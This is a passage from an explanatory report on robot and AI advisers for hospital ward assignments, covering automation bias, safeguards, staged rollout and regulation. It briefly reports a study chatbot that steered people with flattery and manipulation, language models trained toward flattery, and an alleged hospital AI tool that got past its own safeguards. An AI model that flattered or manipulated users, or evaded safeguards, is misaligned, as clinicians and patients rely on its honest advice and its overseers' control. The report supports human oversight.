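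On a ward, a nurse could tap her choice on a tablet before the robot speaks. The program would need to rank the options before receiving her answer, so that it could not copy her. It would make sense to require nurses to choose first only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Forced pauses and other cognitive forcing

Asking clinicians for their own choice first is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Other forms make people wait for the advice or request it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians, warns that without such features, junior clinicians could lose the habit of critical thinking.

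The best-known figures come from a study of lay people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), which tested cognitive forcing with AI advice. Participants had to find the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal and choose a replacement. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it in 64% of choices with simple explanations and 48% with cognitive forcing. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the drop from 30% to 26% was not significant.

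When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing still did much worse than people without AI. The cognitive forcing group found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw simple explanations and 49% for those without AI.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 lay participants talked to a chatbot that used manipulative techniques, such as flattery, to steer their choices. They followed it in 71.7% of decisions without a warning and still did so in 53.7% when a warning appeared at the time. People who also had to write a reply to the warning followed it in 63.0% of decisions, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. A brief warning may work as well as one that demands more effort, although the study tested manipulation rather than unintentional errors, such as a robot recommending the wrong bed for a patient.

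The simulated labour ward had a mild forced pause, since the accept and reject buttons did not work until the voice had finished. Both advisers had this pause, so its effect is unknown. At that experiment's rate of eight or nine suggestions in four hours, a 30-second pause for each would have added about four minutes. That is acceptable on a quiet shift, but a nurse arranging an urgent caesarean needs a way to skip it. Waiting does not tell her what to check, so a better design might use the pause to direct her to a particular fact.

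### Missing data and changes to the system

A robot can also tell the nurse what information it lacks, such as a recent examination or a colleague's return time from a break.

A program can report that a field is empty, but it can't report a missing fact that has no field, such as which room on the Boston ward had heart monitors. Hospital records nearly always have gaps, so if a robot listed them all, nurses would soon learn to ignore the list. The robot should mention a gap only if filling it could change the recommendation. Jabbour and colleagues' results also suggest that telling clinicians about a gap can change their decisions in unexpected ways.

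A nurse who is told of an update learns that her past experience with the system may no longer be a good guide. If the notice made her judge the system afresh, she would lose trust in a faulty update as quickly as a new user would, provided she recognised the bad suggestions. A short notice is unlikely to have so large an effect. If the update improved the system, the notice would also make her distrust better advice for a while.

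Morey and colleagues warn that fixing one fault can introduce others, so nurses need to be told even about repairs. At the start of a shift, the robot could tell them which kind of advice had changed, such as room suggestions, and show a few past cases in which the old and new versions gave different advice. Nurses would soon ignore a generic message about improved performance.

### Training with wrong advice

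Training can prepare nurses to notice an AI's errors on a shift. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which an AI gives deliberately wrong advice, along with a pause to reconsider whenever its advice conflicts with the patient's condition. This recommendation is not evidence that the training works.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* showed that teaching people about AI is not enough to prevent over-reliance. In Jackson and colleagues' review, educational interventions did not affect trust in AI, and knowledge of AI either had no effect on performance or made it worse. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then ranked diagnoses before and after using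 a chatbot. Their accuracy improved with the chatbot, but this does not show that the lecture helped them resist bad advice.

Practice that includes wrong advice may work better. Clinicians on the simulated labour ward accepted bad advice less often in their second trial with it, whereas the radiologists described in *Augmentation or erosion?* had practised only with correct suggestions and did badly when the advice was wrong. But neither experiment compared people who had practised with wrong advice to people who had not.

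A hospital could train nurses in a simulation like the Boston researchers', mixing plausible errors among good suggestions and showing each nurse afterwards which errors she had accepted. This training takes nurses away from the ward. It could also make them too suspicious if it contained far more bad advice than they would meet at work, so instructors should tell them how often the real system is wrong.

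### Choosing a body, or none

A robot can give advice with a voice, a face and gestures, but these don't indicate whether the advice is right unless designers make them do so. The labour-ward experiment showed no clear difference in errors between robot and computer, so a hospital that only wants advice has little reason to buy a robot. If a hospital already uses a robot to make deliveries, there is no firm evidence against having it give advice aloud as well.

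Gestures might be the most useful feature of a robot's body. People in the mock fire looked at the robot instead of the exit sign, so a ward robot could point to the relevant line on the whiteboard to direct attention away from itself. Its voice could also sound less certain when the program's confidence is lower, though that would need testing.

Designers should be more careful about making robots seem attentive, because students with the attentive robotic dog accepted more of its wrong answers when it had searched badly. A robot face that looked pleased when the nurse agreed could have a similar effect. The robot's job title may also affect trust, since French healthcare workers trusted a robot more when researchers introduced it as a character. A title such as "bed-planning tool" suggests a more limited role than "assistant charge nurse".

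Removing a robot's body does not stop clinicians from being polite to the system. Some physicians in Everett and colleagues' study thanked an AI that they knew only as text on a screen.

Staff can help make these choices. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-week workshop in which 22 people, including healthcare workers, programmers and artists, designed robots for an emergency department, a rehabilitation facility and a sleep clinic. They went from sketches to full-size prototypes, which can reveal problems with space and discomfort that drawings miss. The robots were meant to do chores rather than give advice, but a hospital could have a full-size prototype give some deliberately wrong advice to test whether nurses reject it.

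The argument for making a robot likeable is that staff are more likely to use it and to forgive an occasional mistake. If its advice is usually good, a nurse who gave up on it after one error would lose far more good suggestions than bad ones.

People can like a robot whose advice is poor. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more, or were more eager to use it, did worse when it was wrong. Everett and colleagues note that a common training method rewards language models for pleasing the people who rate them, which encourages agreement and flattery. In *AI Watchdog*, when the chatbot flattered people, they followed it in 77% of decisions and flagged the flattery as manipulative only 4% of the time.

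The case against giving the robot a likeable manner seems stronger, because that manner would keep encouraging nurses to accept its advice after the advice got worse. Showing nurses the robot's recent record could also persuade them to tolerate an occasional mistake, and the record would get worse if the advice did. On a ward, however, somebody would first have to judge which suggestions had been good.

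### One suggestion from start to finish

At 2.00 a woman arrives in labour. Ana, a nurse, has one patient. The whiteboard lists that patient as 6 cm dilated at 12.50, but she is now fully dilated and about to deliver, and nobody has updated the board. Beth, another nurse, has no patients, but a planned induction at 2.30 will need a nurse. The robot proposes assigning the new woman to Ana, which would keep Beth free for the induction.

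This is bad advice, because Ana will soon be unable to leave her first patient. The resource nurse should give the new woman to Beth and postpone the induction if no other nurse is free by 2.30.

| Feature | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Blocking impossible advice | No. Each woman counts as 1 on the board, and Ana's capacity is 2. |
| Showing confidence | Probably not. The suggestion looks sound on the recorded facts, and other models would see the same facts. |
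| Declining to advise | Only if the system withholds advice when an examination is out of date. |
| Explaining the advice | Not if the robot just reports that Ana has one patient. It might if the robot gives the time of the last examination. |
| Asking for the nurse's choice first | Yes, if she has recently seen Ana's patient. If she relies on the board, she may choose Ana too. |
| A forced pause | Not if she spends it looking at the same board. |
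| Showing missing data | Probably, if she follows up the warning that there is no recent examination. |
| Announcing changes | No, unless a recent update caused the suggestion. |
| Training with wrong advice | Possibly, if she has practised with out-of-date boards. |
| A friendly face or voice | No, and it might make the suggestion harder to refuse. |

A well-designed exchange might combine three of these features. The resource nurse first taps Ana's name because the nurse, like the robot, is relying on the board. The robot also suggests Ana, but adds that her patient was 6 cm dilated at 12.50 and that it has no later reading. It points to that entry on the board, and the accept button stays inactive for a few seconds. The nurse calls the room, learns that the woman is about to deliver, and gives the new patient to Beth.

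The call might take half a minute, and it happens only because the robot mentioned the old reading. If someone had entered a wrong reading at 1.55, the robot would have had no gap to report. The resource nurse would probably have accepted the advice, and Ana might then have been the first to object.

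## Using a robot adviser on a working ward

Ana might have corrected the robot straight away if she had heard its suggestion. Most experiments pair one person with one robot, but many people on a ward know things that the robot and the resource nurse do not. The hospital's rules and the law affect whether those people can act on what they know.

### Robots in clinical teams

The most relevant research on teams involves a robotic crash cart that helps staff find emergency supplies. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) tested the cart at a two-day training event for 115 healthcare workers, including nurses and doctors in advanced training. Twelve teams of nine or ten people had 15 minutes each to treat a mannequin of a critically ill one-year-old while actors playing relatives cried, shouted and interrupted. The cart named the right drawer aloud for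 four teams and flashed a light on it for another four, while the remaining four used an ordinary cart. Two physician assistants operated the robot from a hidden tablet, so the study compared ways of giving directions but did not test whether a robot could work them out itself.

People whose cart spoke reported less effort than those whose cart used lights (p = 0.021) or those with the ordinary cart (p = 0.019). However, only 45 of the 115 people returned the workload questionnaire, and the overall test across its six scales was not significant (p = 0.086). The analysis also treated teammates' answers as independent, although one calm leader could make the task easier for a whole team. According to the paper's summary, speech led to lower mental demand than either alternative, but the difference was significant only in the comparison with lights. Only 23 people answered the questions about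 working with robots, and their average answers were near the midpoint whether the cart spoke or flashed.

The main experiment in *Help or Hindrance* took place in a laboratory, where all 84 participants rated their workload. They worked in teams of three or four, and each tried three versions of the cart. Thirty-nine had a clinical background, though 33 of them had six months' experience or less. Participants reported the lowest workload, and found the cart most useful, when it named drawers aloud and used lights as reminders to give medication. The researchers had shortened its phrase from "Kindly open drawer 1" to "Drawer 1" because people in the pilot started searching the drawers before the longer sentence ended. A resource nurse in a hurry might be equally impatient with a robot's long explanations.

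A weakness of the preferred combination is that the whole team needs the medication reminder, but only people who can see the cart will notice its lights, a risk the researchers acknowledge. Neither study reports how many reminders teams missed or how quickly they found supplies. Neither deliberately gave teams wrong directions, so the studies don't show whether a team that finds the cart easy to work with would also follow it to the wrong drawer.

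### Who hears the advice and who can object

Tanjim and colleagues cite 2019 research by Taylor and colleagues on using robots to empower nurses to "stop the line". The phrase comes from factories where any worker who spots a fault may halt the assembly line. In a hospital, it means a nurse may halt a procedure that looks unsafe, even if a senior doctor is leading it. A robot could make this easier by raising the concern itself or supporting the nurse who does. In Pusceddu and colleagues' experiment, participants rarely gave up their own answers when one of the two robots agreed with them.

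But a robot's advice can also reinforce a clinician's mistake. If it recommended the same unsuitable room as a senior obstetrician, a junior nurse who objected would have to contradict both recommendations.

When a robot speaks at the whiteboard, everyone nearby can hear it. This helps if one of them has the missing fact, as Ana did. But speaking aloud also makes the advice more awkward to reject, particularly if a doctor or a patient's family has just heard it, and could reveal private details about a patient.

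As a compromise, the robot could address the resource nurse quietly and send its suggestion to the phones of the nurses it names. A nurse could then reply, for example, that her patient is about to deliver. The resource nurse should treat that reply as new information rather than a vote against the robot, and still make the decision herself. Otherwise, some nurses might object just to avoid difficult patients.

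### How advice becomes an order

Advice given to a resource nurse can become an instruction when it is passed on to another nurse. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes such a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. Hart was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's software flagged a newly arrived patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In response, the charge nurse told Hart to take the patient to a room immediately. Hart could no longer simply dismiss the alert, because doing so would have meant disobeying a supervisor.

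Hospitals can also remove the power to override. HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, schedules shifts with Timpani, software it developed with the data company Palantir. Timpani has no physical body and plans shifts weeks ahead instead of placing the next patient, but it is a useful case because nurses and managers disagree about who can change its decisions.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, opens with a fictional nurse, based on several real ones, who spends a week looking for somebody on staff who can override the scheduling system and finds nobody. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes one nurse in the research, who works at a psychiatric centre in Missouri. She said nobody there could change the published schedule, and staff could reach the Nashville team that controlled it only through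 the app. HCA replied that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it.

Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), summarising a Wired investigation, reports that some local managers could edit schedules at first. Nurses told Wired that they now have to send problem shifts to the central team. In HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), a director at a Tennessee hospital described reviewing the schedules for accuracy, which does not necessarily mean being able to change them. These accounts may describe different places or times.

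The nurses' union National Nurses United protested against Timpani in Tampa on 2 December. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports a union survey in which nurses who use the software said it made understaffed shifts more likely. Palantir has previously called the union's claims baseless. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes another survey, on hospital AI more generally, in which only 38% of nurses felt safe overriding it.

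Most of these sources have a stake in the argument.

| Source | Basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states, and a workshop with about 60, all union members | Describes its health research as "action-oriented" and concerned with workers' dignity |
| National Nurses United | Survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani | Represents nurses at 20 HCA facilities, 18 of which are starting contract talks |
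| HCA Healthcare | Its own records and staff interviews | Designed the software and benefits from lower scheduling costs |
| Black Book Research | Survey of 202 nurses in August 2026 | A research company that studies healthcare technology |

The details of the union's contract talks come from WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026), and the AI Now Institute describes its aims in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the nurses' experiences are. HCA, which employs about 100,000 nurses, argues that 16 union members are not a reasonable measure of the software.

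HCA reports that the software honours 98% of requests for days off, but a nurse in Missouri told Wired that within a year, essentially everyone at one facility had to work on a day they had requested off. Both could be nearly true. If a nurse requests two particular days off each week and the software refuses 2% of such requests, she has about an 88% chance of losing at least one day off in a year. The 98% figure also doesn't measure whether each shift had enough nurses, which is the more serious complaint.

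The Black Book survey suggests why nurses might accept advice even when they are free to refuse it. Fifty-seven per cent said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective despite missing context. If a busy nurse can accept a suggestion with one tap but has to write a paragraph to reject it, she will accept more suggestions, both good and bad. Her response bias (c) will fall even though the robot is no more persuasive.

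Hospitals can correct this by making rejection as quick as acceptance and giving the nurse on duty the final say, which charge nurses already have with the patient-assignment tool in San Francisco. Engineers still need to know why nurses reject advice, since the Boston researchers learned about the room with the heart monitors from nurses' reasons. Nurses could record their reasons at the end of the shift or choose them from a short list.

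### Introducing the adviser in stages

Nobody seems to have tested a complete plan for introducing a robot adviser on a ward. Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, recommend that hospitals involve nurses in choosing AI, monitor safety events and give nurses a way to escalate concerns. The advice is reasonable, but it comes from a review of 14 sources, mostly other reviews. One of those reviews covered 93 studies of AI in nursing and found that only 7% had tested it in real clinical settings.

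A hospital could start with a simulation that tests staff and robot together. An accuracy score for the software alone is not enough, because Morey and colleagues found that the same kind of display helped or harmed nurses depending on the prediction. The simulation should mix good, mediocre and bad advice. The labour-ward experiment used only the program's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked suggestions, but a mediocre one, such as an assignment based on an hour-old examination, may be the hardest to judge. Some groups should get the same advice from a screen, and others no advice. Labour nurses and doctors should take part too, so that the hospital can see who speaks up.

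A group of nurses could help write these cases, because they would know which boards go out of date and which rooms lack equipment. UCLA Health's *AI tools are reducing burnout* describes one such group, about 20 nurses from different specialties who try out AI tools and comment on their design. This is the hospital's own account, and it does not establish that the group made any tool safer.

The next stage would be silent running, in which the program makes suggestions on the real ward but nobody caring for patients sees them. Experienced resource nurses would later compare the suggestions with what the ward did. At the labour-ward experiment's rate, the program would produce about 1,500 suggestions in a month. Reviewers should include some cases where the program's suggestion matched the nurse's decision, because both may have been based on the same out-of-date board. They should also judge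 each suggestion by what staff could have known at the time, not by how it turned out.

Silent running tests the advice but not people's reliance on it. To test reliance, the hospital could let the robot speak during a few daytime shifts, and only about decisions that are easy to reverse. The nurse should approve every suggestion before it is carried out. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, reviewed 93 systems for care at home and elsewhere outside the ward. Only four had reached sustained use, and all four left the action to people, whereas 22 of the 93 prepared or took action themselves. This fits a cautious approach but is weak evidence for it, because four systems picked at random from the 93 would all have been advisory about one time in four.

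Once the robot is in use, the hospital should track how often nurses accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. The second is much easier to measure. If reviewers judge 300 randomly chosen suggestions a month and 5% are bad, they will have about 285 good suggestions and 15 bad ones. The good ones are enough to estimate the rejection rate to within about four percentage points. But if nurses accepted three of the 15 bad ones, the true rate of accepting bad advice could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. A ward would need many months of reviews to know whether its nurses were relying on the robot too much, so it should also keep running simulations with planted errors.

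The hospital should decide in advance what would make it switch the robot off. With 300 reviewed suggestions a month, it might do so if 25 or more were wrong. A robot that was still wrong 5% of the time would reach that number by chance in only about 1% of months, while one whose error rate had doubled would reach it in about 85% of months. A month is too long to wait after a dangerous suggestion, so the resource nurse should also be able to turn the robot off at any moment. After a software update, the hospital could return to silent running for a while.

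A stopping rule is useless if managers can ignore it, so somebody outside the project, such as the head of patient safety, should have the power to enforce it. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* describes a lawsuit in which a former Mayo Clinic leader alleges that a hospital AI tool with a 67% error rate got past its own safeguards.

Staff must also feel able to report mistakes, including those they caught in time. In the Black Book survey, 33% of nurses said AI had made them less willing to report a near miss, and 51% said their hospitals used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. If nurses expect reports to count against them, the hospital will hear less about the errors it most needs to fix. The hospital could keep these reports out of performance reviews and have each one record what the robot suggested, if anything, and what information it had.

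Hospitals also need to keep the underlying data. Bot Mutiny reports that a former HCA data science manager has alleged in court that the company routinely deleted the data Timpani used, making its schedules impossible to audit. HCA had not formally responded in court when Wired published its investigation.

### The rules in force

In the United States, the first legal issue is whether the adviser is a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains when decision-support software is not one. As Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) sets out in its transcript, the software has to meet four conditions:

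- It does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, without directing them.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It also states that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The experiments with clinicians support this claim about bias less clearly than one might expect, but a nurse who has two minutes to find an operating room will have trouble checking how a program ranked the options.

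An adviser that only matches nurses and rooms probably falls outside the device rules because choosing a nurse is not prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act separately excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as software for appointment schedules and admissions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has classed some documentation software as administrative, so that software does not have to meet the four conditions.

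The answer could change if the robot did more. A program that analysed the baby's heart trace to predict which women would need a caesarean would fail the first condition. Advice to postpone an induction is a harder case because it manages the ward's workload but also changes when a woman gets treatment. Gombolay and colleagues' mathematical formulation covers the timing of inductions as well as nurses and rooms, so a hospital that wanted the robot to advise on all three would need legal advice.

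Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override that output and to stop the system. Being able to override the system probably matters more than being aware of the bias, since doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors.

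These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027.

Annex III does not mention ward assignments, but two of its categories could apply to them, whether or not the system has a physical body. One covers systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal characteristics. A program that considered only free beds and current workloads would probably fall outside this category, while one that used a nurse's seniority or past performance might well fall inside it. The other covers systems that triage emergency patients, which could include an adviser that decided which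 woman should wait.

Some US states restrict what a hospital can call the robot. Oregon's House Bill 2748, passed in 2025, bars AI and other nonhuman entities from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". California's Assembly Bill 489, from the same year, prohibits wording that implies an AI system's care or advice comes from a licensed professional. Both laws cover names and presentation, not the quality of the advice. Calling a robot a "bed-planning tool" should be acceptable under either law, but calling it an "assistant charge nurse" would risk violating them.

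Bot Mutiny reports that California has also passed Senate Bill 947, which stops employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire workers and requires human review and written notice. This would help a nurse whose hospital punished her automatically for rejecting too many suggestions. It would not stop a manager from reviewing the same record and reaching the same decision, and it does not give her a right to override the robot. National Nurses United has asked hospitals for that right, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency.

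Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use AI tools without telling them who is responsible for an error. An assignment adviser could make this worse, because it may count as an administrative tool and so not be regulated as a medical device, even though a poor assignment can delay a caesarean. A hospital can settle part of this in its own policy. It could promise not to discipline a nurse who rejects advice in good faith, and accept responsibility when a nurse follows a bad suggestion after making reasonable checks.
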